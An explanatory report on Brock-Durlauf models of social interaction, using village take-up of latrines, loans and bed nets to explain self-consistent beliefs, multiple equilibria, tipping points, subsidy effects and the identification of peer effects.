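# Brock-Durlauf models of social interaction: self-fulfilling beliefs, multiple equilibria and evidence from village take-up

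## What does the model describe, and what are its parts?

The Brock-Durlauf model describes yes-or-no choices that people make as members of a group. The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf developed it in papers from 1995 to 2007. It applies when an option's appeal to a person depends on how many others they expect to choose it, as can happen with finishing school or smoking. Economists have also used the model, or close relatives of it, to study whether households in poor villages take small loans, build latrines or buy mosquito nets.

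Mobarak, Levinsohn and Guiteras (2019), in *Demand Estimation with Strategic Complementarities*, studied all 18,254 households in 380 neighbourhoods of Tanore district, in northwest Bangladesh. In their first survey, in 2011, 39.8% of households owned a hygienic latrine and 30.8% of adults regularly defecated in the open. Suppose that every household in one of these neighbourhoods (about 48 households on average) is offered a cheap latrine and must answer this week, before it knows the others' answers. Each household will think about the price and the walk to the fields, and probably also about how many of the others will say yes.

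### Why the others' answers matter

Shame is one reason a family's decision to own a toilet depends on its neighbours. A family loses face by defecating in the fields when most of its neighbours own toilets, but not when everyone uses the fields. Economists usually call this conformity.

The health gain from a latrine can also depend on how many neighbours build one, because a family whose neighbours still use the fields remains exposed to their germs and may see little improvement in its children's health. Building costs can depend on neighbours too, since households that buy together can split the cost of a mason's trip or a load of concrete rings. With loans, the contract itself may link borrowers. Some microfinance lenders use joint liability, which makes the members of a borrowing group responsible for one another's debts. A woman offered such a loan has a direct interest in who else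 accepts, because the group can't form without enough takers, and each extra member might later help repay her debt or default and leave her to help repay theirs.

A product does not always become more attractive as more people take it up, though. Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya (2022), in *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions*, used data on insecticide-treated bed nets in rural Kenya. A household there may buy a net because it fears that its neighbours' nets will drive mosquitoes to its own beds, or it may decide not to buy one because it thinks those nets already keep malaria down.

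Strategic complementarity means that people gain more from taking an action when they expect others to take it too. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, distinguished this from a spillover, which is any effect of one person's choice on another's payoff. If my neighbour's latrine makes the pond cleaner, and I enjoy the cleaner pond equally whether or not I build a latrine, I benefit but have no new reason to build. Complementarity requires that my neighbour's choice increase the difference between my payoff from building and my payoff from not building, because my decision depends only on that difference.

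### Payoffs and learning

A neighbour's latrine can also influence a household by letting it see what a latrine is like. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, divided the effects of one person's action on another into effects on preferences, constraints and expectations. Shame affects preferences, and sharing a mason's fee affects constraints. Learning affects expectations, because the household sees what others chose and how it went, and revises its view of the product.

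Learning differs from the rest in that it would have no effect if every household already knew everything about latrines, while shame, germs and the mason's fee would matter as much as before. Learning also requires some households to go first and others to watch. A payoff that depends on others' choices affects behaviour even if the whole village decides at once, because each household can act on what it expects the others to do. Learning can easily discourage people from getting latrines, if the first few pits flood.

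How villagers influence each other matters when planning a subsidy. A handful of demonstration latrines may be enough if villagers mainly learn from each other, but will change very little if they mainly care about the share of households that build.

In the Brock-Durlauf model, as written in this report's equations, a person's payoff depends on others' choices. Estimates of this interaction may also include the effects of learning. In the bed-net case, Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that the measured strength of the interaction may combine conformity, learning, fear of mosquitoes diverted by neighbors' nets, and free-riding, and that data on who bought a net can identify only the sum of these effects.

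### The ingredients

A household either adopts or doesn't, and it adopts when adopting is worth more to it than not adopting. The difference in value is the sum of three terms.

The private payoff index, *a*, measures how attractive the product is to a household that expects nobody else to adopt. It includes the effects of price and income. If *a* is well below zero, most households would not build a latrine if they expected nobody else to build one.

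Each household has a reference group, the people whose expected choices enter its payoff. This is usually the village, but Mobarak and colleagues chose the smaller neighbourhood, reasoning that germs and social pressure are probably strongest there. The take-up rate, *p*, is the share of the group that adopts, between 0 and 1. The interaction coefficient, *b*, is how much the index rises when the expected take-up rate goes from 0 to 1. A household that expects the rate *p* therefore has the index *a + b p*. In this version, every adopter in the group has the same influence.

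The last part is a random taste, which only the household knows. The grandmother may have bad knees, for example, or there may be an old quarrel with the mason. The household adopts when *a + b p* plus its taste is above zero. An outsider who knows the index *a + b p* but not the taste can only give a probability of adoption, F(*a + b p*), where F is an S-shaped curve that converts the index into a probability. F is the logit curve, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), if tastes follow the logistic distribution, and the probit curve if they follow the normal distribution.

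As an invented example, let *a* be −2 and *b* be 3, with the logit curve. A household that expects no neighbours to build has an index of −2 and builds with a probability of about 12%. If it expects half of them to build, the index is −0.5 and the probability 38%. If it expects all of them to build, the index is 1 and the probability 73%. The probit curve gives 2%, 31% and 84% for the same three indices, because the standard normal distribution is less spread out than the standard logistic. Coefficients from logit and probit studies are therefore on different scales, and a reader has to convert them before comparing them.

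### Why this is a game

So far the household's expectation could be anything. To determine it, economists model the households' choices as a game. *Identification of Social Interactions* (Blume, Durlauf and colleagues, 2010) describes one in which all households choose at the same time and have incomplete information. Each household knows its own taste, its neighbours' visible characteristics and the conditions the whole village shares, but not its neighbours' tastes. It can therefore work out how likely each neighbour is to adopt, but not what that neighbour will do.

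Each household's plan in this game is to build if its taste for building is at least as strong as some cut-off. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of such plans, one for each household, in which no household could expect to do better by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. "Nash" refers to this condition, and "Bayes" refers to each household averaging over tastes it cannot see.

Suppose, with the numbers above, that everyone expects half the village to build. Only 38% then do, so a household that understood its neighbours would not have expected half. In equilibrium, beliefs must be self-consistent, meaning that the take-up rate everyone expects is the rate that results when they act on it. In symbols, *p* = F(*a + b p*).

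Blume and colleagues note that without this condition, or some other restriction on beliefs, the model fits any pattern of choices in which nobody picks an option that is worse for them whatever the others do. The model also assumes that a household ignores its own influence on the others' expectations. This seems harmless in a large village and a little less so among 48 families, where one household is 2% of the total.

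The assumption that tastes are private is perhaps the model's oddest for a village, where neighbours probably know each other's circumstances. *Local Interactions* (Özgür 2010), a survey of the theory, describes the alternative of complete information, in which everyone sees everyone's type before choosing. Private tastes keep the Brock-Durlauf version simple because, in a large village, the differences between households average out, and the expected take-up rate is all a household needs to know about the others.

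### Why neighbours behave alike

Villages often differ sharply in take-up, and households in the same village often resemble each other. The model offers one of at least three explanations.

An endogenous effect is the influence of the group's choices on a member's choice. For example, a family might build a latrine because it expects most of the village to build one and does not want to be the exception. In the model, *b* measures this effect.

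A contextual effect is the influence of a group's characteristics on its members' choices. For example, a family builds because many of its neighbours went to school and talk about hygiene, and would have done so even if none of those neighbours were going to build.

In a correlated effect, neighbours behave alike because they face the same conditions, without influencing one another. For example, the soil is sandy and pits collapse, so nobody in the village builds, and each family would have decided the same alone. If the villagers know about the soil but the data do not record it, the soil is an unobserved village effect.

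Blume and colleagues show that several explanations could account for the link between growing up in a poor neighbourhood and not finishing high school. Poor parents may invest less in their children's education or pass on weaker skills. The adults in the neighbourhood may set a discouraging example. The schools may be bad in ways that no one has measured. Pupils may also copy one another, which is the only endogenous effect among these explanations.

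Which effect is at work matters because an endogenous effect makes an intervention influence other families too. If a charity pays for ten latrines and this effect is present, those latrines give an eleventh family a reason to build. Educated neighbours and firm soil can also help, but they don't make one family's latrine a reason for another to build.

Whether data can distinguish these explanations is a question of identification, which asks whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine a single value for a parameter. Suppose a researcher surveys every household in one very large village and finds that exactly half have built. Under the logit curve, *a* = 0 with *b* = 0 produces a take-up rate of one half, but so does *a* = −1 with *b* = 2. Neighbours have no influence in the first case and considerable influence in the second. More data from the same village would not distinguish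 the two cases. Data from other villages might help, but a village's average choice can move so closely with its average characteristics that researchers cannot separate the two influences. Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem in 1993.

### Where the model came from

The economist Thomas Schelling described the basic idea decades before Brock and Durlauf. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with ice hockey players who went without helmets. One had told *Newsweek* that this was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Schelling plotted the payoff to each of two options against the number of people choosing one of them. If the curves cross so that each option is better when enough people choose it, there are two stable equilibria, in each of which everyone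 chooses the same option. People can get stuck at the worse one while each waits for the others to switch. Everyone in Schelling's diagrams has the same payoffs, which makes it hard to represent a village where 38% build and their neighbours don't.

The model's assumption that tastes vary came from the study of commuters. Daniel McFadden, an economist who developed the statistical analysis of discrete choices, recalls in Access Magazine that he realized in the 1960s that people with different tastes would choose differently from the same options, so the theory should predict probabilities. He tested the idea on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips, while McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden concedes that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons,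 because it overestimated how far people would walk to a station. In the notation used above, his model has *b* equal to zero.

Cooper and John, working in macroeconomics, wanted to explain how an economy can get stuck at a low level of activity when a better one is possible. They proved that, in a general class of games, several equilibria can exist only if there is strategic complementarity. They stressed that complementarity is not sufficient, because the response to others must also be strong enough.

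The mathematics is closely based on the Curie-Weiss model of magnetism in physics, in which each atom is a small magnet that points up or down and responds to the average direction of all the atoms. Physicists call this a mean-field approach. An outside magnetic field corresponds to *a*, the pull between atoms corresponds to *b*, and heat varies the atoms' directions much as private tastes vary households' choices. If the pull is strong enough compared with the heat, a piece of iron can stay magnetised in either direction with no outside field. Unlike atoms, households in the village model respond to the average they expect, but the expected rate equals the actual rate in equilibrium, so the equations are the same apart from a change of scale.

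*Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* (Brock and Durlauf 2001, manuscript dated October 1995) combined logistic choice with a desire to conform. It showed that several self-consistent averages exist once the interaction passes a certain threshold. Their 2007 paper, *Identification of binary choice models with social interactions*, examined what researchers can learn from choice data. It showed that if nothing restricts the unobserved village effects, any account of how people choose has a rival, with different unobserved effects, that fits the same data exactly.

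## How can a belief about take-up make itself true, and when can several do so?

Brock and Durlauf's threshold follows from a calculation about one household, whose choice ω is 1 if it adopts and −1 if it does not. The household's payoff has three parts. The first is private advantage, hω, so a positive h means that the typical household leans towards adopting for its own reasons. The second is a conformity penalty, −(J/2)(ω − m)², where m is the average choice the household expects from the others and J measures how much it minds standing out. The third is a random taste for each option.

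When we expand the square, only the term Jωm affects the household's choice, because ω² equals 1 whether or not the household adopts and m² is outside its control. The gain from adopting is then 2h + 2Jm − ε, where ε is the household's taste for staying out minus its taste for adopting. Brock and Durlauf assume that ε follows a logistic distribution, so the probability that ε is below z is 1/(1 + e^(−βz)). The parameter β is large when households have similar tastes and small when their tastes vary widely.

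The household adopts when ε is below 2h + 2Jm, which has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2β(h + Jm))). The average of choices coded 1 and −1 is twice that probability minus one. This simplifies to tanh(βh + βJm), where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. In equilibrium this average equals the expected one:

m = tanh(βh + βJm)

The take-up rate, which runs from 0 to 1, is *p* = (1 + m)/2. Substituting gives *p* = F(*a + b p*), where F is the logit curve, *a* = 2βh − 2βJ and *b* = 4βJ. Here h measures the private lean of a household that expects half the others to adopt (m = 0), while *a* describes a household that expects nobody else to adopt. The two are related by *a + b*/2 = 2βh, and the sign of this quantity is used in one of the theories below about where a village ends up.

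### Why there is always at least one answer

The curve F(*a + b p*) gives the take-up rate that results when everyone expects a rate of *p* and acts on that expectation. It is S-shaped when *b* is positive. On a graph with the expected rate on the horizontal axis and the resulting rate on the vertical axis, beliefs are self-consistent where the curve meets the 45-degree line.

If everyone expects a take-up rate of 0, a few households with a strong taste for the product adopt anyway, so the curve starts above the line. If everyone expects a rate of 1, a few refuse anyway, so it ends below. Because the curve is continuous, it must cross the line somewhere in between. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map of a solid shape such as a disc or a cube into itself leaves at least one point where it was. Oscar Volpe's *Discrete Choice with Generalized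 Social Interactions* (2026) uses the general theorem because its villages contain several types of household, each with its own take-up rate.

### When there are three

The curve starts above the line, so its first crossing takes it below. It can meet the line again only if its slope exceeds 1 somewhere. The slope of F(*a + b p*) is *b* times the density of tastes at the point of indifference. For the logit curve, this slope is *b*F(1 − F), which reaches its maximum of *b*/4 when F is one half. So if *b* is 4 or less, the slope never exceeds 1, and the village has exactly one self-consistent belief whatever its private payoffs. The normal density peaks at about 0.399, so the probit threshold for *b* is 1/0.399, or about 2.51.

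When *b* is above the threshold of 4, several equilibria are possible. If *a* = −*b*/2, one half is always an equilibrium, because the index there is zero. The curve is steeper than the 45-degree line at that point, so it crosses from below the line to above it. Because the curve starts above the line and ends below it, it must also cross on each side of one half, which gives three equilibria. An S-shaped curve can't cross the line more than three times. Its slope rises and then falls, so it equals 1 at no more than two points, and one such point must lie between any two neighbouring crossings.

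Gordon, Nadal and colleagues (2007), in *Discrete Choices under Social Influence*, show that the same rule holds for any smooth distribution of tastes with a single peak, with the critical interaction equal to one divided by the height of the peak. They measure everything in standard deviations of taste. In those units the logistic threshold is 2.205, which is equivalent to *b* = 4 because the standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of 1.81. The probit threshold is still 2.51, so the two thresholds are much closer than 4 and 2.51 suggest. A published interaction coefficient of 3 is above the threshold if it comes from a probit and below it if it comes from a logit.

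The height of the peak matters because it determines how many households can be close to indifference at once, and only those households change their minds when their expectations change. Blume and colleagues give the same explanation for the case where tastes vary a lot. Many people then have private reasons so strong that no expectation about others would change their choice, and the rest are too few to sustain two different outcomes.

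There are three solutions only if *b* is large and *a* lies in a middle band. If the product's private appeal is very high, nearly everyone takes it whatever they expect others to do, and if it is very low, nearly everyone refuses. The band's edges are the values of *a* at which the curve just touches the line. The slope there is 1, so *b p*(1 − *p*) = 1, which gives *p* = (1 ± √(1 − 4/*b*))/2. Substituting each *p* into *a* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − *b p* gives the two edges.

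For *b* = 5 the band runs from about −2.66 to −2.34, so a village has several equilibria only if between 6.6% and 8.8% of its households would adopt even if they expected nobody else to. For *b* = 6 the band runs from about −3.42 to −2.58, or from 3.2% to 7.0% of households, and for *b* = 8 from about −5.07 to −2.93. A village with *b* just above 4 therefore has several equilibria only by near coincidence, and an estimate that *b* is above 4 doesn't show that any particular village has more than one.

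### One village, three beliefs

For example, both conditions hold in a village with the logit curve, *a* = −3.2 and *b* = 6. The equation *p* = F(−3.2 + 6*p*) has solutions at 5.3%, 60.3% and 90.1%. In a neighbourhood of 48 households, that is two or three latrines, 29 latrines or 43.

The households are the same in both outcomes, with the same incomes and tastes, and they face the same price. If everyone expects 5% take-up, a typical household has an index of about −2.9, and about 5% of households adopt. If everyone expects 90%, the index is about 2.2, and 90% adopt. An outsider who asked around would find people's expectations were right both times, and could easily conclude that these villagers dislike latrines in the first case or like them in the second.

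Suppose the villagers start with some other expectation. They act on it, see the take-up rate that results, expect that rate next time, and so on. The table shows the take-up rate after each of several rounds.

| Everyone first expects | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 45% | 38% | 28% | 11% | 5% |
| 65% | 67% | 69% | 72% | 79% | 89% |
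| 100% | 94% | 92% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

If villagers expect half the village to build, almost nobody ends up building, but if they expect 65%, nearly everybody does. The dividing line is 60.3%, which is an equilibrium because a village that expects exactly that rate gets it. It is a tipping point because the curve's slope there is 1.44, so an expectation one point too high or too low produces a result about 1.4 points off in the same direction, and the error grows each round. At the other two equilibria, 5% and 90%, the slopes are 0.30 and 0.54, so errors shrink and the village returns to the equilibrium.

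An equilibrium in a single group is therefore stable exactly when *b p*(1 − *p*) is below 1. Volpe shows that for almost all taste distributions the number of equilibria is finite and odd, and that if *d* of them are stable, at least *d* − 1 are unstable. He expects researchers to observe stable equilibria in practice. If a survey finds a village at 60%, take-up there is probably still changing, or the village has different parameters.

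The rounds can represent seasons in which people watch what happens and adjust, or steps in a single household's reasoning, in which it predicts what the others will do, then what they will do given that prediction, and so on until the prediction stops changing. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, although real villagers perhaps rely more on watching than on reasoning.

### How a temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect

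Now suppose take-up in the village is 5%, and a charity offers a subsidy that raises the private payoff index by 0.8, from −3.2 to −2.4. For a household that expects nobody else to adopt, this raises the probability of adopting only from 3.9% to 8.3%. But −2.4 is outside the range that allows three equilibria, so the low equilibrium disappears and the only one left is at 97% take-up.

Under the watch-and-adjust process, take-up rises slowly at first, to 11%, 15% and 18% in the first three rounds. It reaches 50% in the ninth round, then jumps to 65% in the tenth and 92% in the twelfth. When the subsidy ends, *a* returns to −3.2, which restores all three original solutions. Take-up is now above the tipping point, so it settles at 90% and stays there.

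If the charity runs out of money after the ninth round, when take-up is 50%, it falls back to 5%. An evaluation in the sixth round would find take-up at 28% and rising, but one done two years after the early withdrawal might find no effect. A subsidy worth 0.5 would not work however long it lasted, because *a* = −2.7 is still inside the band. Take-up would rise to about 12% and fall back once the subsidy ended. The subsidy has to be worth more than about 0.62 to remove the low equilibrium.

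A larger subsidy for a shorter time can be cheaper. A subsidy worth 1.5 gets this village past the tipping point in three rounds. If the charity pays each adopter in each round, the total comes to about 1.8 index units per household in the village, against about 2.5 for the smaller subsidy over ten rounds.

The 2014 paper *Facilitating adoption of Internet technologies and services with externalities via cost subsidization* argues that, for products such as network services, a temporary subsidy can change the final level of adoption only if there are several equilibria. The natural target for the subsidy is the boundary between them, beyond which adoption grows without further support. If a village has only one equilibrium, take-up returns to its earlier level after the subsidy ends, however generous it was.

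Take-up can also collapse from the high equilibrium to the low one, and in this village that takes a smaller change. The high equilibrium disappears if *a* falls below −3.42, a drop of only 0.22, compared with the rise of 0.62 needed to move the village up. A modest price rise could cause that drop. Take-up would then fall from 90% to about 4%, and restoring the old price would bring it back only to 5%. The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, describes the same pattern for a restaurant whose customers like it full. Over a range of prices, the restaurant can be either busy or nearly empty. If the owner slowly raises the price and then lowers it again, the number of diners at a given price can differ between the rise and the fall. Physicists call this hysteresis, and Bouchaud concludes that tastes and prices alone no longer determine the outcome.

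This story assumes that people expect roughly what happened last time, which the equilibrium condition does not require. If expectations only had to be correct, take-up in the village could drop from 90% to 5% on the day the subsidy ended, provided everybody thought that everybody else would stop. The story also fits some products better than others. Households that decide every year whether to take a loan can go round the whole loop. A latrine lasts for years after its subsidy ends, though the family may stop using it or not rebuild it when the pit fills.

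### The social multiplier

Smaller changes don't move a village between equilibria, but the interaction amplifies them all the same. Suppose that the village is at 90% and the price falls a little. Some households that were nearly indifferent now adopt. That raises the rate everyone expects, which brings in a few more, which raises it again. Each step is *b p*(1 − *p*) times the one before. The total is a geometric series, and it comes to

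1/(1 − *b p*(1 − *p*))

times the direct effect. At the high equilibrium *b p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.54, so the multiplier is about 2.2. For every ten households that the price cut wins over directly, about twelve more follow because of the others. At the low equilibrium the multiplier is only 1.4, since few households there are near indifference.

The formula is exact only for very small changes. If *a* rises by 0.1 from the high equilibrium, take-up rises by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if expectations stayed fixed, a ratio of 1.9. If *a* falls by 0.1, take-up falls by 2.4 points, compared with a direct effect of 0.9, a ratio of about 2.6. The multiplier grows as the village approaches the edge of the band and becomes infinite at the edge, where the high equilibrium vanishes. At the tipping point, *b p*(1 − *p*) exceeds 1 and the formula gives about −2.3. The negative sign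 means that the tipping point falls when the product becomes more attractive, so the village needs fewer adopters for take-up to rise to the high equilibrium.

The multiplier also affects forecasts for targeted subsidies. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared predicted demand for bed nets in Kenya with and without the interaction. In their example, a planner currently offers the subsidy to 40% of households. Extending it to 60% raises demand by more than a model without interaction predicts, because the extra buyers also encourage households that get no subsidy. Cutting it to 20% likewise lowers demand by more than that model predicts.

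### What decides between the equilibria

Requiring expectations to be correct rules out 50% as a forecast for the example village but leaves both 5% and 90% possible. A researcher who wants to predict a policy's effect has to know which of the two the village will reach. Shantanu Chadha (2026) points out in *When the Norm is Wrong* that a unique equilibrium allows such predictions without a selection rule. The easiest way to guarantee one is to assume that interactions are weak, as many applied papers do. Chadha instead assumes that households respond less than proportionally, so that a 10% rise in their neighbours' expected adoption raises their own by less than 10%. Either assumption removes the problem by excluding villages like the example village.

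Researchers whose models allow several equilibria need to explain how one of them comes about. Volpe assumes that villagers correctly anticipate which equilibrium they are in. He justifies this by supposing that they all begin with the same expectation and reason forward from it, as in the table. This leaves open where the shared expectation comes from.

The obvious source of these expectations is history. If last year's rate was 5%, people expect 5% this year, and a village can continue to have few latrines because it had few before. Bouchaud thinks this kind of trapping is common in large systems of interacting people. History explains persistence well, but not as well why one village started high and its neighbour low. Any small difference in the early years is enough, such as a school project or an energetic local official, and the cause may have left no other trace by the time anyone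 collects data.

Leaders might also move a village from one equilibrium to another, because people watch them. In the example village, a leader who builds a latrine raises take-up by only about two percentage points in a neighbourhood of 48 households, which is not enough to move it away from the 5% equilibrium. The leader would have to raise everybody's expectation of take-up from 5% to above 60%. A public promise by thirty families at a meeting might do that, as might a rule that nobody has to build until enough others have signed up. In Chadha's analysis of Indian microfinance, the best households to subsidise are often village leaders, because households there seem to respond more to the neighbour most inclined to take part than to the average one. That model has only one equilibrium by construction, so the leaders raise take-up within it and do not move the village to a different one.

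Blume and Durlauf (2003), in *Equilibrium concepts for social interaction models*, derive the selection from chance. In models of this kind, households reconsider from time to time, each with a fresh random taste, and respond to what the others are doing. Now and then, by luck, enough of them switch in the same direction to carry the village across the tipping point. It can cross either way, but one of the crossings is easier. Over a very long time, as Blume and colleagues summarise the result, the village spends most of its time near the equilibrium with the highest average utility, which is the one on the side that h favours. (Whether "highest average utility" means that villagers are really better off there depends on why they care about one another's choices, which is a separate question.)

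In the example, *a + b*/2 is −3.2 + 3, or −0.2, so h is slightly negative and the 5% equilibrium is favoured. A household that expects the others to split evenly would rather not adopt. Game theorists call the better choice under that assumption risk-dominant. The tipping point gives the same answer because, at 60%, it is further from the low equilibrium than from the high one.

In a village of 48 where one randomly chosen household at a time reconsiders, this process spends about three thousand times as long below the tipping point as above it. A temporary subsidy could still have a lasting effect, because in a village that starts at 90% take-up, each household has to reconsider about a hundred times, on average, before the village first drops below the tipping point. With a yearly loan, that takes about a century. In a village ten times the size, the wait is millions of times longer, since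 chance has to push many more households the same way at once. The long-run result is therefore useful for small groups that decide often. For a large village, history is the better guide, because the long run is too far off for anyone to see.

Whether a village can cross from one equilibrium to another by chance also depends on what the random taste stands for. Gordon and colleagues distinguish tastes that people draw afresh at each decision from tastes that differ between people but stay the same. Both lead to the same curve and, in a very large population, the same equilibria, but they differ over time. If a household's taste reflects a grandmother's bad knees, it will be the same next year, and once the village is at an equilibrium no household has any reason to change. Chance crossings then need some other source of change, such as families moving in and out.

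*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) treats this sort of noise as a policy tool. It studies a population locked into a wasteful technology and a control parameter that governs how much people experiment, which corresponds roughly to the spread of tastes here. Raising the parameter for a while makes the old equilibrium disappear. In one worked case, the share using the wasteful technology drops abruptly from 69% to 15% at that point, and the population stays with the new technology when the parameter returns to normal.

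Doubling the spread of tastes in the example village halves both *a* and *b*, to −1.6 and 3, and leaves a single equilibrium at about 40%. This is below the tipping point that applies when tastes return to normal, so take-up then falls to 5%, even if it was 90% before the doubling. A wider spread of tastes favours whichever option people prefer when they expect an even split. It helps when the planner wants that option, whereas a subsidy can be used to promote either one.

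### When households differ

So far, all households have had the same *a* and *b* and have differed only in their private tastes. Visible differences, such as wealth, can add equilibria. Blume and Durlauf, in an early draft of their paper, looked at a population in which half the people lean privately towards an action and half lean against it. This population has one, three or five equilibria, depending on the strength of the interaction and the spread of tastes. With *n* different private payoffs, there can be from one to 2*n* + 1 equilibria.

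A village can have five equilibria. Suppose half the households are richer, with *a* = −4, and half are poorer, with *a* = −16, while *b* is 20 for both. These values are extreme, to make the pattern clear. Three of the equilibria are stable. In the first, about 1% of households adopt; in the second, 50% do, nearly all of them richer; and in the third, 99% do. The other two are tipping points, at about 16% and 84%. A charity that got this village to 50% might think it had reached everyone who could be persuaded, when a large enough second push would bring in the other half.

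If households' private payoffs are spread smoothly across the village, with no clusters, the differences have the same effect as more varied tastes and make a single equilibrium more likely. According to Gordon and colleagues, whether such differences add equilibria depends on the number of peaks in the distribution. With one peak there are at most two stable outcomes, and more than two require separate clusters of households.

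The number of equilibria also depends on who influences whom, because a belief can make itself true only if its effects come back to the people who hold it. Volpe replaces the single coefficient with a table of coefficients, one for the effect of each type of household on each other type. If influence runs only one way, the equilibrium is unique and stable however large the coefficients are. Suppose that ordinary households copy the village leaders, while the leaders ignore both the ordinary households and one another. The leaders' take-up rate then depends only on their private payoffs, and it determines what everyone else does.

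Where influence does return to the type it came from, Volpe shows that a single stable equilibrium is guaranteed if, for every type, the absolute values of the coefficients acting on it sum to less than one over the peak of the taste density. This threshold is again 4 for the logit and about 2.51 for the probit. The stability of any given equilibrium can be tested precisely by weighting each type's coefficients by the density of households near indifference and finding the resulting matrix's spectral radius, its largest eigenvalue in absolute size. The spectral radius measures the total feedback, and the equilibrium is stable if this number is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. For a single type, it is the slope of the curve.

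### When others' adoption puts people off

If *b* is negative for everyone, as it might be where people rely on their neighbours' bed nets, the curve slopes downwards and crosses the line only once. There is then exactly one equilibrium, but this does not guarantee that the forecast is reliable.

Volpe shows that a village may not settle at its equilibrium even when there is only one, because that equilibrium can be unstable. With *a* = 3 and *b* = −6, the only equilibrium is 50% take-up. If people expect 55% of households to buy nets, only 43% do. If they then expect 43%, 61% buy, and the next two rounds give 34% and 72%. The swings grow until take-up alternates between about 7% and 93%, and everyone's expectation is wrong in every round. These swings depend on the whole village reconsidering at once. If only half the households reconsider in each round, the swings die out and take-up settles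 at 50%. A tipping point in a village with positive interactions is unstable however many households reconsider at once, so its instability deserves more concern.

With two groups, negative interactions can bring back multiple equilibria. Suppose two hamlets dislike each other. Each has *a* = 3 and a coefficient of −6 on the other's take-up rate, and neither cares about its own. If the first hamlet's rate rises, the second's falls, which raises the first's further, so the two negative effects form a positive loop. There are two stable outcomes, with 93% of one hamlet and 7% of the other adopting, or the reverse, and an unstable one at 50% in both. In Volpe's example, two groups would each benefit from a vaccine but want to differ from each other, and in each stable outcome a majority of only one group takes it. He proves that such systems behave like those with only positive interactions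 as long as the loops, taken together, do not make people less likely to adopt when more of their own group does. Several stable equilibria then exist exactly when there is an unstable one.

A village may also contain both people who want to do what most others do and contrarians who want to do the opposite. Blume and Durlauf's early draft considers a population that privately leans towards an action. When tastes vary little, there is a single equilibrium if the two groups are the same size and social interactions are equally strong for both. If the contrarians are a small enough minority, there are two more equilibria, in both of which most people decline.

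## Do villagers' beliefs have to be correct, and the same for everyone?

The baseline model assumes that every household in the village expects the same take-up rate, *π*, among the others and acts on this expectation without seeing what the others do. It also assumes rational expectations, meaning that *π* is correct on average. A neighbourhood of 48 households that expects 5% take-up may end up with one latrine or five, but its expectation won't be consistently too high or too low.

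### One belief for the whole village

Brock and Durlauf assumed a common belief, and Bhattacharya and colleagues later worked out when it follows from the game. Suppose that every villager knows the conditions the village shares and that, given those conditions, tastes are independent across households. A family then learns nothing about what other families will do from its own taste, income and price, so everyone forecasts from the same information.

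If villagers' beliefs are all correct, they must also be the same, so half the village can't expect 5% adoption while the other half expects 90%. A household's forecast, *π*, is the average probability of adoption among the other *N* − 1 households. If we multiply *π* by *N* − 1 and add the household's own probability of adopting, F(*a + bπ*), we get the expected number of adopters in the whole village, which is the same for everybody. When *b* is positive, this sum rises with *π*, so only one value of *π* can produce it. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that beliefs must be the same under the stricter condition that *b* is below the threshold for multiple equilibria. The example village, with *a* = −3.2 and *b* = 6, doesn't meet that condition, but its households still share one belief at each of its three equilibria.

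The derivation fails if neighbours' tastes are correlated. A family living near a pond full of mosquitoes wants a bed net more than most and can guess that its neighbours want one too, so it expects higher take-up than a family on a dry hill does. Researchers can't observe these tastes, so they can't observe the beliefs that depend on them.

Bhattacharya and colleagues show that the problem shrinks as a village grows, provided the village also covers more ground. A family's own taste tells it only about the tastes of nearby households, and these become a smaller share of the village. Suppose a family's taste leads it to raise its estimate of the probability that each of its five nearest neighbours adopts by 20 percentage points. This raises its expected take-up rate by about 2 points in a group of 48 households, and by 0.2 points in a village of 480. In the Kenyan bed-net data, the average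 distance between households was more than a kilometre in every village and close to two in most, so the argument fits well there. It fits a neighbourhood of 48 households in Tanore less well.

The proof also needs the same limit on the strength of the interaction, so it does not cover villages with several equilibria. And it assumes that villagers know whatever they have in common, which is doubtful when a product is new. A family that tries a latrine and likes it has learned something about latrines in general, which tells it as much about what distant households might think of them as about what its neighbours might think.

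Yang and Lee (2017) estimated a model in which beliefs vary with private information, using the 2011 National Youth Tobacco Survey. They found significant peer effects on smoking among young people, and that assuming everyone holds the same beliefs biases the estimates.

### Beliefs about one's own contacts

A household may care about its relatives and friends more than about the village average. Lee, Li and Lin (2014), in *Binary Choice Models with Social Network under Heterogeneous Rational Expectations*, extended the Brock-Durlauf model to this case. Each person forms expectations about their own contacts, taking the contacts' characteristics into account. In this report's notation, let wᵢⱼ be the weight that household i gives to household j, with each household's weights adding up to 1. The probability that household i adopts is then

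pᵢ = F(aᵢ + b Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pⱼ)

The sum is household i's belief about the take-up rate among its contacts. Each household has one equation, so a neighbourhood of 48 has 48 equations in 48 unknowns. An equilibrium is a set of probabilities that satisfies them all. The baseline model is the special case in which all households have the same *a* and weigh all the others equally. On a network, households can hold different beliefs that are all correct, because each forecasts the choices of its own contacts.

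Beliefs that differ across the village allow outcomes that a single village-wide belief rules out. Suppose the example village consists of two equal-sized hamlets, and one in fifty of each villager's contacts lives in the other hamlet. One hamlet can then stay at 6% take-up while the other stays at 88%. If the share is one in ten, people in the high-take-up hamlet have too many contacts in the low one to sustain 88%, so take-up there falls and both hamlets end at 5%.

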